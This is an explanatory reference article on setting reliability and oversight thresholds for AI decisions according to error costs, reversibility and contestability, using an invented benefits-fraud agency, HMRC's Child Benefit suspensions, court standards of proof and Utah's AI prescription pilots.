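# Setting deployment thresholds for AI by the stakes and reversibility of decisions

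## What a deployment threshold is and what it applies to

Organisations use AI systems to make decisions or to influence the ones people make, such as which invoice to pay, which applicant to interview or which scan a doctor should read first. These systems make mistakes, so someone has to set a deployment threshold, which is the reliability and human oversight a system must have before anyone may use it for a given decision. Similarly, a learner may drive with an experienced driver in the next seat but must pass a test before driving alone.

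Most people would expect a program that looks for tumours to meet a higher standard than one that recommends socks. It is harder to say which properties of a decision should raise the standard, and by how much. The obvious candidates are how much harm an error does, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the person affected can get it corrected. Existing schemes weigh these very differently, and some omit one or more of them.

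### The terms

Regulators and companies sort systems or uses into tiers, and everything in a tier carries the same obligations. Hardly anyone sets a separate threshold for each decision. Driving licences work the same way. Lorry drivers take a harder test than car drivers, but the test is the same whether they will carry gravel or petrol, unless there is a further tier for dangerous goods.

The stakes of a decision are how much people can gain or lose by it and how many people it affects. Deciding whether yesterday's chicken is still good has much higher stakes for a wedding caterer than for someone making their own lunch.

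Reliability is how often a system decides correctly under the conditions in which people use it. A smoke alarm that passes every laboratory test is still unreliable in a kitchen where it goes off each time someone makes toast.

The reversibility of a decision is how fully, how quickly and at what cost someone can undo its effects. A user can restore a file from a computer's recycle bin in full with one click. After the user empties the bin, a specialist may need several days to recover half of the file, at a cost greater than the file was worth.

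A decision is contestable if the person affected can learn of it, challenge it and get it corrected. A parking ticket is fairly contestable because it is left on the windscreen and gives the reason and an address for objections. A decision can be easy to reverse but hard to contest. For example, a bank can unblock a card in seconds, but that is little use to a customer abroad if nobody at the bank answers the phone.

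Human oversight is a person's power and practical ability to check, stop or override a system. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal has the power to stop the car, but has the practical ability only while paying attention to the road.

### Models, uses and actions

People who argue about AI thresholds often apply them to different things. Some mean thresholds for a model, the trained AI program considered apart from any job it might do. The safety frameworks that AI companies publish set thresholds for models based on their capabilities. If tests show that a model could, say, give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, the company commits to stronger safeguards before release.

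Others mean a use, which is a job that someone gives a system. The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by the uses their providers intend. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

A threshold can also apply to a single action. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks by operating other software, and their users or makers commonly set permissions for each type of action. An agent might be free to read a calendar but need a person's approval before it pays a bill.

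This reference covers uses and actions rather than models in themselves, because the cost of an error, the chance of undoing it and the means of contesting it depend on the decision a model is used to make. Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig, computer scientists at Kaiserslautern, illustrated this with recommendation software in a proposal published by the German consumer federation vzbv (2019). The same learning method can select clothes for an advertisement, news stories or medical services. A bad clothing recommendation does almost no harm, but a bad medical one could steer a vulnerable person towards an untested treatment. Krafft and Zweig suggested that society might do better to keep learning systems out of that kind of advertising altogether.

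In their other example, even the data stay the same and only the audience changes. YouTube's autoplay function queues the next video for adults and toddlers alike. The writer James Bridle noticed that, for small children, the suggestions drifted towards strange clips that seemed to have been stitched together at random. Bridle hypothesised that some accounts were producing such clips to suit the recommendation software. Adults would click away when bored, which is a safeguard even though nobody designed it. That safeguard is missing when a parent puts a toddler in front of the screen, because the toddler can't click away.

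A simple program can need a higher threshold than a sophisticated one. A twenty-line rule that cuts off someone's electricity, for example, deserves more scrutiny than a very large model that suggests names for pets. Germany's Data Ethics Commission (2019), an expert body set up by the federal government in 2018, treated AI as one kind of algorithmic system, with much the same ethical and legal problems as the others. It wanted assessors to examine everything from the training data to the setting in which the system runs, including the people involved.

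A use can also be too broad a unit for setting a threshold. Handling e-mail is one use, but mistakes in drafting a reply, sending it and deleting the whole mailbox have very different consequences. A single threshold for that use will be too strict for drafting or too lax for deletion.

### From levels of automation to classes of risk

The earliest influential scheme came from research on undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely operate unmanned vehicles fitted with mechanical arms and sensors. Divers were reaching dangerous depths, and nobody could yet build a robot that would do varied jobs alone, so the practical question was how an operator and a computer should divide the work.

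This led to a scale of ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, a person does everything. At successively higher levels, the computer offers options, recommends one, carries it out if the operator agrees, and acts unless the operator objects in time. At the highest level, it decides and acts without regard to the operator. The scale came to be used far beyond undersea work, and the levels of driving automation, which describe who drives and not how safe the car is, are a similar kind of scale. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

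The scale is useful for describing who does what, but as a guide to how much to automate, it leaves out the main consideration, which is what happens when the computer is wrong. For example, letting a computer move a mechanical arm unless someone objects is the same level of automation whether the arm is picking up a stone or cutting a cable.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out to give designers a basis for choosing how much to automate. They first split the single scale of automation into four, one each for gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. A hospital monitor, for example, can collect a patient's readings with no human help and still leave the choice of drug entirely to a nurse. They then named criteria for deciding how far to go on each scale. The primary criterion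 was automation's effect on the people who work with it, and the secondary criteria were its reliability and the seriousness of the consequences of its decisions and actions. Treating consequences as secondary makes sense for a cockpit or a control room, where the person at risk of harm is often close to the controls. It fits less well where the operator is an official and the person harmed is in another town.

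Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed grading algorithmic systems by "criticality", or potential for harm, which depends on how severe a harm would be and how likely. Severity covers the rights at issue, the loss to each individual (including losses that are hard to put in money), the number of people affected and any wider damage to society. The Commission proposed five levels. Systems at the first level have no or negligible potential for harm and need no special measures. At the second, operators might have to publish a risk assessment or accept checks after the fact, and at the third they might need a licence before they start. At the fourth, where the potential harm is serious, a regulator could monitor the system continuously through a live connection. Systems at the fifth level would be completely or partially banned.

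In this scheme, the Commission listed reversibility among the factors that influence how likely harm is, alongside the complexity of the decision and the part the algorithm plays in it. This is defensible, because a mistaken decision may never cause harm if someone reverses it quickly enough. But a mistake that nobody can reverse is also a worse mistake, and it would be more natural to count that under severity. Combining everything into one level also creates a practical problem. Two systems can both be at level three, one because its errors are expensive and the other because nobody can reverse its errors, yet they need different remedies.

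Krafft and Zweig's 2019 proposal used two dimensions: potential harm to individuals and society, and how easily someone can get a fresh assessment after a wrong one. Their example was car insurance priced using a device that monitors the customer's driving. A wrong score costs the customer money, but drivers could still choose an ordinary policy from many insurers. If that choice disappeared, they wrote, a new assessment of the same software might even lead to a demand for a ban.

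*How to regulate algorithmic decision-making* (Krafft, Zweig and König, 2020) keeps potential harm as one dimension and redefines the other as the scope for agency loss, meaning how much room a system has to serve ends other than the legitimate interests of the people it decides about. This is broader than dependence on the decision, which is how the dimension is sometimes described. The room grows when those people cannot switch to another provider or judge the results for themselves, when the system is complex enough to learn things nobody intended, and when no human reviews its output. Together, the two dimensions give five classes, each with an example and a degree of scrutiny.

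| Class | Example | Scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Software picks clothes for a customer, who sends back the ones that do not appeal | None beyond the market: dissatisfied customers leave |
| 1 | A search engine places advertisements | Basic disclosure, and outside tests that compare inputs with outputs |
| 2 | A company selects job applicants | Evidence that the system pursues acceptable aims, for instance that it does not discriminate by sex |
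| 3 | A hospital looks for breast cancer in scans | A full audit of data, design and testing, with decisions that auditors can trace |
| 4 | Weapons kill without human oversight (a disputed case) | No use at all |

The second dimension is close to contestability, but not the same. A person who can leave a bad provider has less need to appeal its decisions, while someone who can neither leave nor appeal has little recourse. Krafft and colleagues singled out state-run systems because people may be unable to opt out of them.

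Both German schemes rank uses by level of concern, but neither gives operators a threshold for how often a system has to be right. The Commission left lawmakers to set the criteria for placing a system on its pyramid. Krafft and colleagues reasonably warned against reading hard boundaries into their matrix, arguing that how much risk to accept is a question of social values and that regulators would still have to examine each case.

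### A benefits agency and suspected fraud

An invented case can help test these ideas. A public agency pays a monthly benefit to people with little or no other income. Most recipients are entitled to the benefit, but some are not, because they have an undeclared job or have moved in with a partner who earns. The agency has too few caseworkers to check every file. A supplier offers software that compares each file with other official records and flags payments that look fraudulent. The agency is considering whether to let the software suspend those payments.

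The software can suspend a payment to someone who is entitled to it (a false positive), which may leave a household unable to pay its rent. It can also let a fraudulent payment through (a false negative), in which case the agency loses public money, some of which it may later recover.

A caseworker who finds that a suspension was wrong can restore the payment and send the recipient the money they missed, but cannot recover the recipient's flat if the landlord has already let it to someone else. How much the agency can undo therefore depends heavily on how soon the caseworker looks, which may in turn depend on the recipient. The agency plans to send a letter that gives the reason for the suspension and invites the recipient to reply with documents. This works for people who receive the letter, understand it and have the documents. Recipients cannot switch to another benefits agency.

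The agency can also choose how much of the decision to hand over to the software, and the Data Ethics Commission distinguished three options. If the software lists doubtful cases, which caseworkers investigate before deciding for themselves, the decision is algorithm-based. If it recommends suspensions to caseworkers who have so little time that they nearly always agree, the decision is algorithm-driven, regardless of the official procedure. If it suspends payments with no one involved, the decision is algorithm-determined. The Commission wanted added protection for the first two kinds as well, because a system that only advises can influence decisions almost as much as one that acts.

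Besides suspending payments, the software could ask a recipient for a missing document while payments continue, withhold part of a payment, or go further by closing the case and demanding repayment of past benefits. All of these actions are part of a single use, detecting benefit fraud. The agency's director asks the supplier a narrower question, which is how often the software must be right before it may stop someone's payments without anyone's approval.

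## How the cost of errors sets the required reliability

The answer to the director's question depends on how bad the agency considers each kind of error. If it judges a wrongful suspension to be nine times as bad as a missed fraud, it can set the cost of a false positive, C_FP, at 9 and the cost of a false negative, C_FN, at 1. These costs need not be monetary. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) also counted wasted time and the severity of an illness as costs.

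### Deriving the threshold

Elkan's rule is to choose the action with the lower expected cost, meaning its average cost over many similar cases. For each payment, the software estimates the probability p that the payment is fraudulent. Suspending it is a mistake only if the recipient is entitled to the money, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of suspending is (1 − p) × C_FP. Continuing to pay is a mistake only if there is fraud, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. The agency should therefore suspend only if

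(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides and dividing by C_FP + C_FN turns this into

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If wrongly suspending a payment has a cost of 9 and paying someone who is committing fraud has a cost of 1, the agency should suspend payment only when the probability of fraud is above 0.9. At a probability of 0.8, suspending has an expected cost of 1.8 and paying has an expected cost of 0.8, so the agency should keep paying even though the person is probably committing fraud.

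The threshold can also be very low. Elkan pointed out that a bank may be right to refuse a large card transaction that is probably legitimate. If missing a tumour is 99 times as bad as calling a healthy patient back for a second scan, a clinic should call patients back whenever the chance of a tumour exceeds 1%. So when the stakes are high, a system may need high confidence before it acts, or it may need to act on a slight suspicion.

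The agency has to measure all its costs from the same starting point. Elkan found that a published set of German loan records broke this rule by assigning a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. A bank that refuses a loan has the same cash flow in both cases, so the two entries should have been equal. The benefits agency would make a similar mistake if it counted the same money as a gain of 1 when it stopped a fraud and a loss of 1 when it missed the fraud. Counting the money twice would lower the threshold from 0.9 to about 0.82.

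### Referring doubtful cases to a person

The agency's third option is to send the case to a caseworker. Chow analysed this option for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In Chow's model, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes it, a system should abstain whenever the expected cost of its best guess is higher than the cost of abstaining.

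Say a referral costs 0.3, which covers the caseworker's time and the delay, and assume for now that the caseworker always reaches the right answer. Suspending without a referral is then worthwhile only if (1 − p) × 9 is below 0.3, so p must be above about 0.967. Continuing to pay without a referral is worthwhile only if p × 1 is below 0.3. Cases with p between 0.3 and 0.967 should go to a caseworker.

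| Probability of fraud | Expected cost of suspending | Expected cost of paying | Cost of referral | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 7.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Pay |
| 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Refer |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | Refer |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.30 | Refer |
| 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.30 | Suspend |

The director would therefore let the software stop a payment alone only in cases where it would be wrong less than once in thirty. Caseworkers also make mistakes, so the cost of a referral should include the expected cost of those mistakes. If a referral costs more than 0.9, it is never worthwhile, because even in the most doubtful case a guess has an expected cost of only 0.9.

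Referral also makes the thresholds depend on the size of the two costs, not just their ratio. Without it, the threshold stays at 0.9 whether the errors cost 9 and 1 or 9,000 and 1,000. With it, if both errors become ten times as costly and a caseworker's time does not, the software may suspend payment alone only above about 0.997 and continue it alone only below 0.03, so people should look at more of the cases.

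The software only has to place each case on the correct side of the thresholds, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, so it doesn't need the exact probability. Errors in the probability estimates can still put cases on the wrong side, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off with such errors.

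A case can also be so unusual that the software's estimate is unreliable. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, where the evidence points both ways, from novel ones, which differ too much from the training data. The software might give a 98% probability of fraud for a recipient who lives on a canal boat and has no fixed address, because its training data contained no similar file. The agency therefore needs a separate check for novelty.

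### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

Suppliers often advertise a single accuracy figure, the share of all cases that a system gets right. This figure treats both kinds of error as equally bad, and it can look impressive when fraud is rare. Suppose the agency pays 100,000 people and 2,000 of them are committing fraud. If it checked nobody, it would still be 98% accurate. A 2% rate is realistic. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, put fraud and error at 2.0% of its Child Benefit spending in 2024–25.

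The invented figures below compare four ways of running the agency for a year, leaving out staff costs.

| Process | Frauds stopped | Frauds missed | Entitled people suspended | Accuracy | Total error cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 98.0% | 2,000 |
| Caseworkers alone | 380 | 1,620 | 20 | 98.4% | 1,800 |
| Software that suspends above 0.9 | 930 | 1,070 | 70 | 98.9% | 1,700 |
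| Software that suspends above 0.5 | 1,400 | 600 | 400 | 99.0% | 4,200 |

Lowering the threshold to 0.5 produces the most accurate of the four processes, but also the worst. It stops another 470 frauds and suspends another 330 entitled people. Accuracy improves because more of the extra suspensions are right than wrong, but each wrong one does nine times as much harm as a missed fraud. Elkan noted that standard learning methods are designed to maximize accuracy and so implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. An agency that installs such software without changing the setting in effect treats the two errors as equally bad.

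A high threshold is very hard to reach when fraud is rare. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates the likelihood ratio a tool needs, which is the share of true cases it flags divided by the share of other people it flags. If 2% of people are true cases, the ratio must be 441 for nine in ten flags to be correct. Software that caught 90% of frauds and wrongly flagged only 5% of entitled recipients would have a ratio of 18. Among 100,000 recipients, 2% of them fraudulent, it would flag 1,800 fraudsters and 4,900 entitled people, so nearly three in four suspensions would be wrong.

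Pollanen studied tools that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit violence before trial. In data from Broward County, Florida, one such tool, COMPAS, flagged violent reoffenders as "high risk" at 4.3 times the rate of other defendants. The flag was right 47% of the time, under a broad definition that counted 17.3% of defendants as violent reoffenders. Pollanen projected that it would be right only 12% of the time at the 3% rate more typical of the period before trial. Rescaling the scores does not help, because it leaves people in the same order of risk.

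To decide whether to adopt a system, an agency must also compare it with whatever it does now, including the errors its staff make and the cases they never reach. In the table, the software set at 0.9 makes more wrongful suspensions than the caseworkers, but its total error cost is lower because it stops many more frauds. Requiring perfection would rule out both, leaving the agency with no checks and a higher error cost than either.

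### One fault repeated over many cases

The comparison with human staff is incomplete if it counts only average error rates. Suppose a million cases go through a process with a 1% error rate. If the errors are independent, there will almost certainly be between 9,700 and 10,300. If they all come from one fault that has a 1% chance of being present, there will be either none or a million. The average is 10,000 either way, but only the shared fault can overwhelm the agency's phone lines, its appeals staff and the local food banks in the same week. Each error then takes longer to correct and does more damage, so C_FP rises with the number of people affected at once.

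HMRC had a fault of this kind in 2025, when it used Home Office travel records to look for people still claiming Child Benefit after moving abroad. A pilot in 2024 had gone well. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported that HMRC then removed a check of payroll data from the early stages. Many travel records showed a departure but no return, including those of people from Northern Ireland who had come home through airports in the Republic of Ireland. Some families had never left. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* described a family who had booked a flight but stayed behind after their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

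HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries. By The Detail's count, it had wrongly suspended payments to about 13,700 families. About 9,600 were ineligible, and some 500 cases were unresolved. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a lower figure of just over 8,000 eligible claimants whose payments HMRC suspended without warning. By either count, thousands of families had the same problem at about the same time, and HMRC handled over 22,500 calls from claimants.

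One advantage of a shared fault is that an organisation can fix it once for everybody. HMRC took steps to improve the process within two to four weeks of the problems emerging. Scattered human mistakes can go unnoticed for years because nobody sees a pattern. Human errors aren't fully independent, since a mistake in the staff manual can mislead every caseworker who follows it. But caseworkers talk to recipients and to each other, so one of them may well question whether so many families really emigrated in August.

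Buying several systems may not restore that variety. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even across companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Copies of one model add even less variety. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters.

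Errors shared between models matter to people who depend on getting a second chance elsewhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently at random. Some of the excluded applicants were no doubt unsuitable, so not all of the difference is error, but an applicant whom the models misjudge will often get the same wrong answer from every employer. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with the underlying theory that a shared scoring rule can suit each organisation that adopts it and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

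### Standards of proof and the Mathews test

Courts also act on uncertain facts, and their standards of proof fit the same formula. In *In re Winship* (1970), the US Supreme Court reviewed the case of a 12-year-old boy whom a family court judge had found to have stolen $112. The judge had used the civil standard of "more likely than not" and admitted that the evidence might not meet the criminal one. The Court required proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Justice Harlan wrote in a concurrence that the standard should reflect the comparative social harm of the two possible errors. In a dispute over money, a mistake in either side's favour is about equally bad, which gives a threshold of 0.5. Convicting an innocent person is far worse than acquitting a guilty one, so the criminal threshold is much higher.

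The law also has a middle standard, "clear and convincing" evidence. In *Addington v. Texas*, Chief Justice Burger (1979) rejected the civil standard for confining someone indefinitely in a mental hospital, because the person has far more to lose from an error than the state does. But he did not require the criminal standard either. A wrongful confinement is easier to undo than a criminal conviction, because doctors and relatives have continuing opportunities to get it corrected. A false negative is also more harmful than in a criminal case, because it leaves a seriously ill person untreated.

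In a survey Pollanen cites, US federal judges put "clear and convincing" at about 75% on average. Pollanen puts "beyond reasonable doubt" above 95%. The formula implies that a false positive is 3 times as bad as a false negative under the first standard and at least 19 times as bad under the second. The agency's ratio of 9 falls between them. Courts have resisted such numbers. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) recounts *McCullough v. State* (1983), in which a trial judge told the jury that reasonable doubt was about seven and a half on a scale of ten. The Nevada Supreme Court reversed the conviction and called reasonable doubt "inherently qualitative".

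*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) is closer still to the benefits case. Officials had stopped Eldridge's disability benefits after concluding from medical reports that he was no longer disabled, and he argued that they owed him a hearing first. The US Supreme Court set out three things to weigh:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of it, and the probable value of further safeguards
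- the government's interest, including the money and work that further safeguards would require

This test concerns how much checking a decision needs before it takes effect. Suppose a hearing at the benefits agency would reduce wrongful suspensions from 10% to 4% of cases. With C_FP at 9, the hearing would prevent an average loss of 0.54 per case, so it would be worth holding if it cost less than that, including any payments to fraudsters before the hearing.

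The Court ruled against Eldridge. It reasoned that written medical evidence was fairly reliable, that he would receive full back payment if he won a later appeal, and that disability benefits did not depend on financial need. It distinguished *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, because welfare recipients might have nothing to live on while they waited. But an appeal took more than a year, and two dissenting justices noted that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture and were sleeping in one bed. The invented agency pays people with little or no other income, so they, like the recipients in *Goldberg*, have a strong case for a hearing before any suspension.

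### Objections to setting thresholds by cost

Some critics reject the whole calculation because it assigns a numerical value to rights. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) describes a businessman who belongs to a group in which 60% of people cheat on their taxes. He is more likely than not to be cheating, yet no judge would convict him on that statistic alone. Raising the threshold doesn't fully answer this objection. If an agency punished everyone with a certain kind of file because 97% of them were committing fraud, the other 3% could fairly complain that it had punished them for what other people did.

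One reply is that any standard short of certainty accepts some wrongful decisions, whether or not anyone writes down a number. Burger similarly noted that guaranteeing error-free convictions would require proof beyond all doubt. This is a good answer to people who dislike numbers, but a weaker one to the man in the tax example, who wants the court to look at evidence about him. The better response is to let rights limit what the formula can be used to decide. A legislature can prohibit some uses outright and require individual evidence in others, and the agency can use the costs of errors to set thresholds within those limits. HMRC has moved in this direction. According to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*, HMRC will no longer suspend payments at the start of an enquiry on travel and payroll data alone, and claimants will get at least a month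 to show that they are entitled.

Another objection is that the people harmed by errors often don't share the gains. In the table above, replacing caseworkers with software set at 0.9 lowers the total error cost from 1,800 to 1,700 but raises wrongful suspensions from 20 to 70, so taxpayers gain while fifty more households go without their income. HMRC estimated that its scheme returned £14 for every £1 spent. Such figures normally compare public savings with public spending and leave out losses such as a family's missed rent. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026) reported that the National Audit Office had criticised HMRC for giving too little thought to the effect on families. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands without Child* quoted a warning that even a short suspension could leave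 poorer households in debt or reliant on food banks.

The burden of errors can also fall mainly on one group. Pollanen modelled two groups with the same rate of violence but policed one more closely, so its innocent members had more entries on their records. In the model, the same tool's flags were right 64% of the time for the less policed group and 11% for the other. In the Broward County data, COMPAS wrongly flagged 14.2% of black defendants who did not go on to commit violence and 4.9% of white ones. An agency can respond by publishing its errors for each group, capping wrongful suspensions and compensating the people it wrongs. Compensation works for late fees but not for a lost home, which is a good reason to weigh wrongful suspensions heavily from the start.

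The costs are a matter of judgement, so whoever sets them largely decides the threshold. *On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) makes this point about juries, whose threshold for conviction would vary by crime with the values given to right and wrong convictions. If the agency's director, under pressure to save money, set the cost of a wrongful suspension at 3 instead of 9, the threshold for suspending would fall from 0.9 to 0.75 without any improvement in the software. This is a serious weakness, and it remains if the costs are left unstated, but stating them at least lets recipients, courts and legislators dispute them.

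Outsiders can also work out how an organisation must have weighed one kind of error against another. According to The Detail's figures, about 41% of HMRC's resolved cases involved ineligible claimants. At that rate, suspending payments before contacting families makes sense only if a wrongful suspension is less than about 0.7 times as bad as continuing to pay an ineligible claim. HMRC could defend this on purely financial grounds, since its estimated savings of £60 million come to roughly £6,000 for each ineligible claim, far more than most families would lose in a few weeks without Child Benefit. But HMRC could also have written to families before stopping any payments, which would have meant paying ineligible claimants for another month or two. The National Audit Office told HMRC to be clear in future about how much risk it would accept.

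Finally, holding back a better system harms people too. If software would miss fewer tumours than a hospital's doctors do, more patients with tumours go undiagnosed every month the hospital waits for it to become perfect. The formula accounts for this harm if the hospital includes the errors it makes now. But it is hard to know whether the system is better under the conditions in which people will use it. HMRC's pilot was successful, but it included the payroll check, so its results were poor evidence for a version without that check.

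## How to show that a system is reliable enough

The benefits agency's supplier says its software can keep wrongful suspensions below the director's limit of one in thirty, and the director wants proof. Lawmakers create the same need for proof when they require good performance in general terms. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy.

The obvious way to test reliability is a trial in which caseworkers check some of the software's decisions and count the mistakes. A trial usually proves less than people expect, and how much it proves depends heavily on the number of cases checked.

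### The rule of three

Suppose the caseworkers check 100 suspensions and find no errors. Software that is wrong in one case in 200 has a 61% chance of passing this trial, while software that is wrong in one case in ten has about one chance in 38,000. Finding no errors therefore rules out high error rates but not low ones.

To find the dividing line, let p be the chance of an error in each case. If the cases are independent, the chance of n correct decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally look for the error rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

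(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system makes no errors in n independent cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The bound is about 3% after 100 error-free cases and 0.6% after 500. Showing with the same confidence that a system errs less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 error-free cases. Each error found raises the bound.

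| Errors found | Upper bound after 100 cases | After 500 cases | After 30,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.9% | 0.016% |
| 5 | 10% | 2.1% | 0.035% |

A system has to be much better than the threshold to have a good chance of passing. For example, 300 cases without an error would show an error rate below 1%, but a system with a true error rate of 0.5% would fail that test 78% of the time.

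The director needs about 90 clean suspensions to lower the bound to one in thirty. In the earlier example, software set at 0.9 suspended 1,000 payments out of 100,000, so it would have to check about 9,000 payments to produce 90 suspensions. Those 90 cases can't be used to estimate how much fraud the software misses, so caseworkers would also have to investigate a random sample of the payments it didn't suspend.

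### Utah's acne prescriptions

In a pilot that began on October 5, 2026, Utah is letting an AI system from the company Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone.

According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two doctors independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI system issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. After that, a doctor reviews only a sample, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. ABC News reports a 10% sample each month, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a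 weekly sample.

To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage can show whether the system often makes choices that doctors reject. But five disagreements in 100 would be good enough to pass, and the true disagreement rate could still be up to about 10%. The absence of serious adverse events proves little at this stage because it depends on both the system and the doctors, who should have stopped any dangerous prescription before the patient received it.

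The second stage is the first to test what happens when nobody intervenes. If 500 patients come to no serious harm, the rate of such harm is probably below 0.6%. A severe reaction that affects one patient in 5,000 would still have a 90% chance of not appearing among them. Harm that takes months to develop could also go unseen, since the company has committed to a minimum of only eight weeks for this stage.

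The sampling in the third stage is a good way to notice that the system has become generally worse, but it will probably miss a single dangerous prescription, which has a one in ten chance of being in a 10% sample. The review of side effects helps if patients notice and report the harm.

These are weak guarantees for a doctor's work in general, but the pilot covers very little of that work. The system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that severe or complex cases go to a human doctor. Limiting what a system can do is often much easier than proving that it will do the right thing. If ordinary code enforces the list of treatments, for example, nobody needs a trial of 30,000 patients to show that the system won't prescribe a dangerous pill.

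However, the list does not limit the harm from what the system overlooks. If a spot on someone's face is an early skin cancer, a harmless cream could delay the diagnosis. Such cases are probably too rare among acne patients for a sample of 500 to show how well the system handles them.

### Agreement with doctors as a measure

Nolla also has evidence from before the launch. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, cited more than 10,000 test cases in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, and the company says clinicians agreed with over 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, 10,000 cases could include nearly 400 disagreements. Some might be about which of two equally good creams to prescribe, and others about a patient who should have seen a doctor at once, so the agreement rate alone is not very informative.

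Doctors also disagree with each other. An earlier Utah pilot uses a system from Doctronic to renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Physicians agreed with 91% of its renewal decisions, according to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*, and the figure rose to 97% after a second physician reviewed the cases. Nolla's 95% requirement lies between those two figures, so a system like Doctronic's would fail after one physician's review but pass after a second. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* noted that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

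Utah set a higher bar for a third system, Legion's, that renews some psychiatric prescriptions. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reported that clinicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and then 99% of the next 1,000. Passing the first stage would rule out disagreement rates above about 3.6%, and passing the second would rule out rates above about 1.7%. A higher bar than for acne makes sense because a mistake with a psychiatric drug can do much more damage.

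### Where testing runs out

For some systems, even one failure in 30,000 cases would be far too many. Designers of software that controls aircraft or nuclear reactors aim for a failure probability as low as one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that a single copy of such a system would run for over a million years, on average, before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

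Developers fix faults as they find them, but the resulting improvement may be too slow to reach the reliability target in any practical amount of time. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which programmers removed six bugs from a program, cutting its failure rate from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%. On that trend, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed. But each remaining bug would cause failures less often than the one before, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

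Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar case in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They argued that someone who starts with no firm view of a system's failure rate and sees it run for a year without failure should give it only about an even chance of running for another year without failure. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood described the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically as "relatively modest".

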